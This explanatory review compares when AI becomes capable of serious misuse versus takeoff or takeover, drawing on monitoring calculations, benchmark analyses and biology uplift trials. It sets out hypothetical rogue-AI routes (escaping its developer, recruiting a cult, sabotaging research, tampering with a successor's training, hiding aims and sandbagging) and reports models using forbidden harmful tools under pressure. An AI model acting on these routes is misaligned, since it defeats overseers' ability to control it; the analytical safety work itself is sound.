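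This result depends on several assumptions. If the group needed only ten good answers, the same monitors would catch it just 40 per cent of the time. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much but accepts that people may disagree. The calculation also treats the queries as independent, but a trick that fools the monitors once might fool them every time. He hopes that the company would ban people before they found such a trick. And if 200 groups tried, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70 per cent. To address this, he would have the company restrict or close the service once the authorities had more than three investigations open.

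Cybercrime is different, because the main danger is that AI makes hacking cheap for the thousands of people who already do it for a living. The harm would build up over many queries, and Greenblatt suggests that a company could keep the damage below 100 million dollars by preventing more than 100,000 of them. But Anterola and colleagues consider a model that can carry out a whole intrusion by itself. On their central assumptions, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public service gives them to keep the added harm under a billion dollars a year. They present this figure as an illustration, based partly on their own guesses, and don't claim that any existing scheme achieves it.

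None of these measures works for an open model, whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download. The user runs it privately, so no company sees the queries. People can also retrain it and remove its safety features, so Anterola and colleagues allow for the possibility that an open model exposes the world to more harm than the same model offered as a public service. The police may still notice someone buying equipment or recruiting helpers, but they could do that before AI existed. Stealing a closed model would have much the same effect as releasing it.

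The researcher could also reply that a misuser who has to hide doesn't need an AI that is good at hiding, because the person can use a false name, split the work between accounts or choose an open model. An AI hiding from its own developer has to do the hiding itself, while the developer controls its computers and can read its written reasoning. So the objection shows that good safeguards can make misuse less likely than its capability threshold alone would suggest, but not that misuse takes as much capability as takeover.

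### Recruits, money and time

Greenblatt's post began as a comment on O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), which argued for making models harder to trick. In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should worry less about both misuse and rogue AI systems suddenly causing human extinction. A reply, almost certainly by Greenblatt, agreed about sudden extinction but argued that the difficulty protects less against an escaped AI than against human misusers.

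In the reply's scenario, an AI escapes from its developer and spends perhaps six months on its project. It acquires money, founds a cult, and has the members build a biological laboratory and develop a weapon there, giving them tens of thousands of queries' worth of help. The followers needn't be competent at the start, because the AI can train them. Ordinary misuse, by contrast, requires someone who wants mass death and has the drive to ask the right questions, get past the safeguards and solve whatever problems the AI can't. There may be few such people. The reply concludes that even if this kind of misuse is unlikely, a rogue AI making such weapons is perhaps more likely.

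This is the best objection to the argument from human help, because it implies that misusers are not the only ones with human helpers and that an AI could recruit them too. But it is mostly about how likely the two dangers are, and much less about how much capability each requires. Founding a cult and running it for months takes more ability than answering its chemistry questions. An AI that could supply drive and organisation to its own followers could also supply them to a terrorist group that lacked them, so the improvement that raises *P*(alone) would raise *P*(pair) too. Determined killers are scarce, which reduces the number of attempts at misuse and may keep serious misuse rare for some time after it becomes possible. On this account, the first catastrophe might not come from misuse, even though AI would still reach the threshold for misuse first.

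Recruiting also carries a risk that the invented example leaves out, since any recruit might go to the police. Recruits make the AI's stages about 7.4 times as likely to succeed overall, so they are worth having unless they reduce its chance of staying undetected from 0.2 to below about 0.03. That margin is wide enough that the risk of informers may not keep an AI from using people. Time is the greater difficulty, because a 6 per cent chance of discovery each week leaves a 0.2 chance of staying undetected for six months but only a 0.04 chance for a year.

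According to the same reply, discovery might not matter so much. A company can cut off a customer who turns out to be a terrorist, but if an escaped AI has copies in data centres that nobody can find, people may know exactly what it is doing and be unable to stop it. Shutting down the internet would be extremely costly and, according to the reply, would only postpone the problem. Concealment would then matter mainly until the escape and for a short time afterwards. In the invented example, an escaped AI that had recruits and no longer needed to hide would be only 2.3 times less likely to succeed than the pair. The researcher's two differences would almost disappear, leaving the question of how much capability an AI needs to escape and stay free.

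### Takeover without a weapon

The comparison so far is between a person and an AI attempting the same plan. But a misaligned AI seeking power has no particular reason to make a weapon, and other plans open to it may need much less physical work.

In another forum discussion, a participant described how AI systems only slightly more capable than people might gain power before there are general-purpose robots. An escaped system could earn money from cybercrime, pornography or other business that AI companies avoid. It could also undercut those companies on ordinary work, since it wouldn't have to recoup its training costs. It could then seek out a rogue state as an ally. Alternatively, a system could stay inside the company that made it, run on its computers without supervision, and interfere with the training of the next model, which might be powerful enough to take physical control later.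 A system could also do its assigned work while quietly sabotaging security or safety research, though the participant found this less clear as a threat than the other routes.

A system that could not break into a well-defended network might not need to if the company's staff had already given it access. The same participant was unsure whether AI systems or human spies were more likely to get a model running without supervision. The part of this danger that came from spies would count as misuse.

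An AI with several routes to takeover is more likely to succeed, because only one has to work. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the AI's chance of taking over with a weapon is 0.0011, as in the example, and that it has two other routes with chances of 0.01 and 0.02. If the routes are independent, its overall chance is about 3 per cent, and nearly all of this comes from the two routes that don't involve a weapon. Someone who looked only at weapons would conclude that takeover was much further off than it was.

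This considerably weakens the argument from physical work but leaves the argument from concealment stronger, because a system working inside a company depends on the staff not noticing until the plan is complete. These routes are also difficult, since an AI can't usefully sabotage research until people trust it with important research, and it can't secretly shape its successor unless it understands how to train one. Most of the routes only get a system into a stronger position. The participant accepted that an escaped AI would still have no physical control over anything and would probably have much less money than the leading AI companies.

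### How steeply the risk rises

The likelihood of a takeover, with or without weapons, depends on more than the AI's skill at carrying it out. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why the risk should grow with capability. One is that more capable systems are more likely to be badly misaligned, meaning that they deceive their developers and work against them undetected. More capable systems can do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read, and their abilities may come increasingly from training on long tasks, which, according to the post, will probably make misalignment more likely.

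People will also use more capable systems for more things, give them more access and check their work less, because this will be very productive as long as nothing goes wrong. More capable systems are also better at gaining power. In the post's breakdown of this last reason, a system might sabotage security or research while doing its assigned work, or it might escape its developer's control. After escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity to take over, which would require great capability even if the developer had been completely reckless.

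Since these factors multiply, Redwood Research expects the risk to rise quickly around the point where AI can replace a large share of human intellectual work. Its post estimates the risk at three levels of capability, defined by how much AI speeds up AI research. The estimates assume that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. At a threefold speed-up, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of AI takeover. At tenfold, the equivalent chance would be closer to 5 per cent, and once AI could do all the research without substantial human help, it would be 25 per cent. Redwood Research describes these guesses as very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems.

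On these figures, the risk grows twentyfold between the first level and the second, and fivefold between the second and the third. A company whose models had tripled its rate of progress might reasonably say that a takeoff had begun, yet the estimated risk of takeover at that point is only one in 400. Takeoff would then have a lower threshold than takeover. Redwood Research gives no figure for misuse, so these estimates don't establish its threshold. They support the researcher if serious misuse becomes possible before AI makes research ten times faster, which seems likely for at least some kinds of attack. They are weaker evidence against the commenter's literal claim about takeoff, because a takeoff could happen openly and with human help.

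The figures also combine a system's capability to take over with its propensity to try. A risk of 0.25 per cent could mean that a system would almost certainly fail if it tried to take over, or that it might well succeed but almost certainly wouldn't try. Only the first would be evidence that takeover requires more capability than misuse. The capability threshold for takeover could therefore be much lower than the estimates suggest.

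Hiding successfully may also require much less capability than taking over. Redwood Research expects bad misalignment to become plausible (more than 5 per cent likely) substantially before the overall risk is as bad as a 3 per cent chance of takeover. This is less likely if models continue to reason in text that people can read, since misalignment might then become plausible only when systems were already very capable and had a lot of access. Redwood considers such a future much less risky overall.

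In a separate forum discussion, one participant supposed that every scheming AI above some capability level *X* could reliably hide its aims, and that takeover became possible only at a much higher level *Y*. Researchers could then study scheming only in systems below *X*, but their methods would have to work up to *Y*. Systems just below *X* would be especially hard to learn from, because a method that seemed to cure one of scheming might only have made it slightly better at hiding. The participant called this scenario relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. It assumes that the systems share enough of their aims that an early one would wait for a later one to take over.

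Another participant doubted that any model would wait in this way for a successor several generations later. They expected the tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations, and therefore to appear in deployed systems long before any of them could kill everyone. Experiments on how well models hide their aims are relevant to this disagreement, but if the first participant is right, the systems that hid their aims best would look the same as systems that had no hidden aims.

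If *X* is far below *Y*, concealment will stop separating misuse from takeover long before takeover is possible. In the invented example, an AI that can hide perfectly but can't recruit anyone is 17 times less likely to succeed than the pair, instead of 83 times. The remaining gap comes entirely from the work it can't do alone. A conditional pause would also become unreliable from *X* onwards, because a system able to hide its aims might be able to sandbag.

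## Statistical studies of whether capability is a single scale

The commenter in the 2023 exchange called misuse risk and general capability "exactly the same thing". If that were literally true, researchers could use a model's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge to predict how much it would help someone make a weapon. Several research groups have compared models' scores across many tests, and a few have included tests of dangerous knowledge.

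### Turning many scores into one

Most of these studies use principal component analysis. A researcher starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. Because benchmarks use different scales, the researcher rescales every column to have an average of zero and the same spread. The method then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, this sum weights every test similarly and is close to a plain average. Researchers often treat it as a score for general capability. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

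How much of the variation the first component captures depends on how closely the tests agree. For *k* tests in which every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The first principal component of standardised scores on twelve tests explains 8 per cent of the variance if the tests are uncorrelated, and 82 per cent if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

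Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). The first component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues could also predict from ordinary benchmarks how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agent skills. This supports the commenter, because a system needs agent skills for a takeoff or a takeover, and in these early models those skills largely improved along with other abilities. But programming ability mattered most for the agent tests, so a model good at everything except programming would presumably have done badly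 on them.

### Hazardous knowledge and the general score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared general capability with dangerous knowledge. They calculated a general capability score for 26 chat models from twelve benchmarks, and the first component captured 70.8 per cent of the variation. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The correlations with general capability were −87.5 per cent for biology, −81.1 per cent for chemistry and −86.0 per cent for hacking.

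The minus signs appear because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer, which gave models lower scores for answering more of these questions correctly. Hazardous knowledge therefore rises with general capability. Squaring the correlation for biology gives 0.77, which leaves about 23 per cent of the variance unexplained. They used a rank correlation, so this is variance in the models' ranks, not their raw scores.

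For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5 per cent correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The twelve benchmarks behind the general score are a closer comparison. If the first component captures 70.8 per cent of their variation, a typical benchmark's correlation with it is about √0.708, or 84 per cent. The biology test's correlation is slightly higher, although the test was not used to compute the general score, so in these data knowledge of dangerous biology tracks general capability about as closely as the skills those benchmarks measure.

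The agreement is partly due to the choice of models, which ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that correlations tend to be higher for tests of models with a wide range of release dates, such as METR's time horizons. Regulators usually want to compare the few strongest models, and the agreement may be weaker among those.

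A multiple-choice exam also measures only part of what a misuser needs. Someone growing a virus has to know what to do when a step fails, and tests of practical virology come closer to measuring that. None of the hazardous-knowledge questions tests whether a model could do AI research, so the study can show that dangerous knowledge rises with general capability, but not that it appears together with the capability for takeoff.

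### Comparing dangerous capabilities directly

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, compared twelve commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026 on three aspects of chemical and biological misuse. They measured knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions, defence by having an AI agent press each model for dangerous help over five rounds, and severity by rating how usable a model's answers were when it complied. The rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity. None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only twelve models even a fairly strong relationship could fail that test.

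Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average knowledge score but differed by nearly 30 points out of 100 in defence. Defence depends mostly on refusals and filters, so this gap may not be evidence against a single scale of capability. A regulator can use it to judge which product is easier to abuse, but both models could be equally capable of helping someone who got past the safeguards.

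Severity is closer to a measure of capability, and its weak relationship with knowledge would be a bigger problem for the commenter if the ratings distinguished more clearly between models. They ranged only from 69 to 78 out of 100. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chatbot model, got 70, while GPT-5.5, which knew far more science, got 73. It seems more likely that the rating method did not separate good answers from mediocre ones than that the older model's answers were almost as useful. An AI judge produced the ratings, and its scores averaged 18 points higher than those of human experts on a sample that both marked.

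Jin and colleagues did not calculate a general capability score and left out long autonomous tasks, so their study can't settle whether misuse and takeoff have the same threshold. But one of their checks is relevant to the commenter's claim. Most of their 3,773 questions covered ordinary science, and only 304 dealt with specific hazards. Ranking the models on those 304 alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. This again suggests that knowing science and knowing dangerous science go together, although 265 of the 304 questions were about chemistry, so there is less evidence for biology.

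### Uneven skills in newer models

Models have changed a great deal since 2024, especially through training on long chains of reasoning and on agentic tasks, but a general factor still accounts for most of the variation in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation among the 96 entries with complete scores, though some entries were the same model at different settings.

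It is less clear what the general factor represents. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so the factor may partly reflect release date. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expected the first component to be largely a stand-in for model size.

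Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores rise together. There may be a single underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters a lot to the commenter's claim. If the abilities are separate, a developer could build a model that was excellent at AI research and poor at biology just by not working on biology.

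Epoch AI found weak evidence for separate abilities. In its data, the first component explained only about half of the variation. Models scored highly on a smaller second component if they were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores on it, which fits the company's emphasis on coding. However, the second component was only borderline significant.

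Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general component's share fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But the later figure comes from four models, far too few to show a trend, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 shows no such fall. Zhu does find that a single score misses some information, since a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variation in the work-like tests and a three-factor summary explained 81 per cent. This small advantage appeared with the best-fitting statistical methods but reversed with some others.

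A statistical model posted on a forum in the late summer of 2026 is more directly relevant, because it gives each AI system four scores instead of one and includes the hazardous-knowledge test. The biology and chemistry parts of that test belong mainly to a scale for scientific knowledge, along with graduate-level science questions and hard mathematics. Long software tasks and other practical jobs belong to a separate scale for agent skills. The best models had passed every group of human experts on the knowledge scale but were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on the agent scale. AI research surely depends heavily on agent skills, so this is some evidence that dangerous knowledge develops well before the capability for takeoff.

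The evidence is fragile because only 6 per cent of the table of scores was filled in, and the calculation did not produce a single set of scales until the analysts added assumptions about which models and people should be better than others. They also thought that the result for scientific knowledge reflected breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. If serious misuse requires a model to guide someone through months of laboratory work, that misuse may also depend on agent skills, and the two risks would then be closer than the knowledge scores suggest.

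### One scale with two thresholds

Even if capability were a single scale, misuse and takeoff could begin at different points on it. Suppose a company releases five models and tests each on biological weapons work and on AI research, and that each ability becomes dangerous at a score of 60.

| Model | Weapons work | AI research | Serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | Neither |
| B | 45 | 20 | Neither |
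| C | 60 | 35 | Misuse |
| D | 75 | 50 | Misuse |
| E | 90 | 65 | Misuse and takeoff |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of exactly 1, because the research score is always 25 points lower. But models C and D are the kind of system that the commenter said nobody could build. If the company releases a model every six months, the interval between the thresholds lasts a year.

Principal component analysis would find a single component here that captured all the variation. It would not reveal the interval, because the method first shifts each column to an average of zero, which removes the 25-point difference. Even a perfect correlation cannot show that two thresholds coincide, and a low one would not show that they are far apart, since one model might happen to cross both at once. To locate a threshold, researchers have to find out what people and models can do at a given level of capability.

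A high correlation would make the researcher's conditional pause easier to run. If all abilities lay on one scale, every developer's models would cross the two thresholds in the same order, and a regulator could use almost any good test to see how close a model was to each. The 23 per cent of variance left unexplained in the biology results makes this less reliable. If that figure applied to raw scores, models with identical general scores would still vary in hazardous knowledge about half as much as the whole group did (√0.23 is 0.48), so a regulator would need to test for the dangerous ability itself.

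### Systems that fall off the scale

Some AI systems can be dangerous in biology while having almost no general capability. Protein and genome models, such as those that designed the bacteriophages, learn from biological sequences as language models learn from text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that further training on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, which could serve both medicine and weapons. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its original training data had included those genomes.

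A genome model poses no takeoff risk and, like the drug-discovery program MegaSyn, is too narrow to be evidence against a claim about general systems. But a general model might learn to operate such a tool for a person who could not use it alone. The general model would then be more useful for making weapons without being any better at AI research, so the capability level at which it becomes a misuse risk depends partly on what other software is available.

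Filtering a general model's training data could also reverse the order of the two risks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing documents relevant to biological threats from a language model's training data, using a set of rules and a machine-learning classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples. The aim was a model with much less knowledge of biological threats and about the same knowledge of everything else, and the filtered models largely met it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that 2026 studies found that undoing this kind of filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after training. Another technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of the model's parameters, which the developer can then delete, so one training run can produce two models, one with the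 dangerous knowledge and one without it.

If a developer combined such filtering with strong training in coding and research, its public model might reach the takeoff threshold before the misuse threshold, at least for biology. Hacking would be much harder to separate this way, because finding flaws in software is part of writing good software, and AI research depends on writing good software.

It may also be hard to keep a very capable system ignorant, because a user could supply the missing documents, or the system could find them or work out their contents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a developer could restore the removed material with fairly few resources, while an outsider would need many. It suggests, much as Greenblatt did, keeping the complete model for trusted users. The safety of the public version would then be weak evidence about the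 safety of the model inside the company. Filtering shows that biology and research ability can be separated on purpose, but not that developers will usually separate them or that the separation would last through a takeoff.

### Capability and propensity

A model's inclination to do harm may have very little to do with its capability. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated tools for 5,874 tasks in hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves). Each task could be done with a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do, but the safe tool always returned an error. The model then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, which might mention a deadline or threaten to replace it. Sehwag and colleagues counted how often the model used the harmful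 tool.

Sehwag and colleagues tested how often models under pressure would break a rule to finish a job. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with general capability was about 0.10, so capability explained roughly 1 per cent of the variation. However, the study measured capability roughly, using ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that breaks rules under pressure also might not try to take power. Other bad tendencies follow capability more closely. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of 66.8 per cent.

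The result does not contradict the commenter, whose claim was about how powerful a system must be, not what it would do. But it does mean that a general capability score is a poor guide to which systems would misbehave. The tendency can also change without any change to the model: when Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names and left the warnings in place, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

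## Trials of people working with AI

Uplift trials measure how much a person can achieve with a model's help, which tests of the model alone cannot show. Researchers give two groups the same task and let one group use AI, while the other has only ordinary resources such as search engines and textbooks. Uplift is the improvement from the AI, usually written as a ratio. If 10 per cent of people succeed without AI and 15 per cent with it, the uplift is 1.5.

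An uplift trial compares people who have AI with similar people who don't, so it provides evidence about the threshold for misuse. It doesn't measure what an AI could do by itself unless the researchers also run the AI with no person involved, as some have. The trials most relevant to the dispute are in biology, the field that best suits the argument from human help.

### Answers on a screen

SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge, such as how to tell why an experiment failed. It has 322 questions, many with images. Each question lists several statements, and respondents get credit only if they pick out all the true ones. The experts who provided the baseline could look things up but could not consult colleagues or AI.

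| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| Novices using models from the first half of 2025 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57% |

The figures for people come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which puts the latest models on a par with teams of top virologists. Anthropic reported the scores of its two Claude models. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, in April 2026, and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Testers run models in different ways, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between the models and the experts is large.

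The novices in the table took part in a wider study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). It gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. However, only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, produced the results for six of the eight sets.

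The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar result for a written plan. According to CSIS, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 10 per cent of people could write such a protocol unaided, about 34 per cent could do so with the model.

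On many of the problems that Zhang and colleagues set, the models did better alone than with a novice using them. The novices apparently didn't know how to use the models well, and may have overruled good answers. This goes against the researcher's argument in the 2023 exchange, which assumed that human help makes an AI more dangerous. If a novice does make an AI more likely to cause harm, it must be through what they contribute away from the computer, by supplying the intent, the money or the physical labour.

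### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Until 2026, most public studies of people using AI in biology covered only written work. One of the best known is a 2024 red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the think tank RAND, in which participants played attackers and planned in text. The models it used are so old that the study is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, RAND's view was that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work.

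In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) noted that nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and the high test scores made it more pressing to find out. The few earlier laboratory experiments were short or had no more than ten participants.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus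 from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, this comparison shows very little. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the success rate of the group without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

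The detailed results showed some signs of a benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. This difference was larger and significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

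The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced novices' success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A modest benefit is most likely, and the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all.

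For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model estimates an uplift of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying that interval to the internet group's success rate of 6.6 per cent would give a rate with AI of between 4.5 and 15.5 per cent. A doubling of the success rate would be very serious when the possible harm is mass death, and the trial could easily have missed one. The trial does make a fourfold uplift unlikely, though Zhang and colleagues found an uplift of that size in on-screen tests with AI models of the same generation. Their ratio measures accuracy on problems and the trial's measures completion of tasks, but that difference alone can't explain so large a gap.

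The trial doesn't show how likely a novice would be to make a virus unaided. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process, all of which would have made success easier. But the participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable.

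### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Many people attributed the result to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing something and watching others do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, smarter models would not help novices much unless the models also became better at teaching manual skills.

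But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out how much this mattered. They looked at one task in which people first had to choose the right components from a supplied set, which a model could in principle do for them, and then assemble the components by hand.

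The original analysis overstated how many people in the AI group had chosen the right materials for this task. It counted 56 of the 60 who ordered materials, and because only 12 succeeded, the difficulty seemed to lie in the handwork. But many of the 56 had ordered several components, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, a success rate of 41 per cent rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

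If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognised the right components may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, wrong advice caused a good part of the failure that looked like lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so how much more they would help is unknown.

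Greater uplift in the laboratory would increase the danger less than proportionally, because laboratory skill is only one of the things a would-be attacker needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

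### Trained biologists

People with scientific training are better able to notice a model's mistakes. Anthropic has run several trials in which biologists with PhDs, but no experience of weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

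| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet, but even the best had two critical failures. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, the difference might also be due to chance.

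An average of 4.3 failures out of 18 means that a protocol passes about 76 per cent of the checks. If the checks were independent, the chance of passing all 18 would be 0.76^18, or about 0.7 per cent. An average of 1.8 failures, the level that Anthropic would find notable, would raise this to 15 per cent. So a moderate improvement in a model might sharply increase how often its protocols are usable. However, a biologist could correct some errors after a failed attempt, and passing one check probably makes passing the next more likely.

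Anthropic's trials measured only protocol writing. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic emphasises is difficult even for experts. The biologists didn't add much in these trials, since the model working alone did about as well as the people it was helping.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to judge how much Mythos Preview would help someone trying to build a weapon. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it would save an expert meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. They found it very good at gathering published research from several fields, but it tended to produce needlessly complicated plans and was slow to challenge a user's bad ideas. In a separate trial, ten biologists used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and outside graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely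 to succeed. A person who can tell good ideas from bad will therefore get more from such a model than a novice will. This probably explains why Anthropic later wrote that a more capable model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards, while the evidence that models help novices in the laboratory remains weak.

### Hiring someone else's hands

The physical barrier will also weaken if a machine can do the work. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, runs a laboratory where robots carry out experiments for remote customers. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which Ginkgo connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to this laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments, which the robots performed. The cost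 fell to $422 a gram, from a previous record of $698.

Scientists still chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 could work. The biggest improvement came when they gave it internet access and data analysis tools, but they also improved the biological materials in the same round, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. Repeatedly making one harmless protein is also much easier to automate than a long process in which each step is different.

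This kind of laboratory is becoming easier to access. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that since March 2026 Ginkgo's customers have been able to describe a procedure in ordinary language and get an immediate quote for robots to carry it out. Writing instructions for the robots is no longer much of an obstacle either, because AI agents outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

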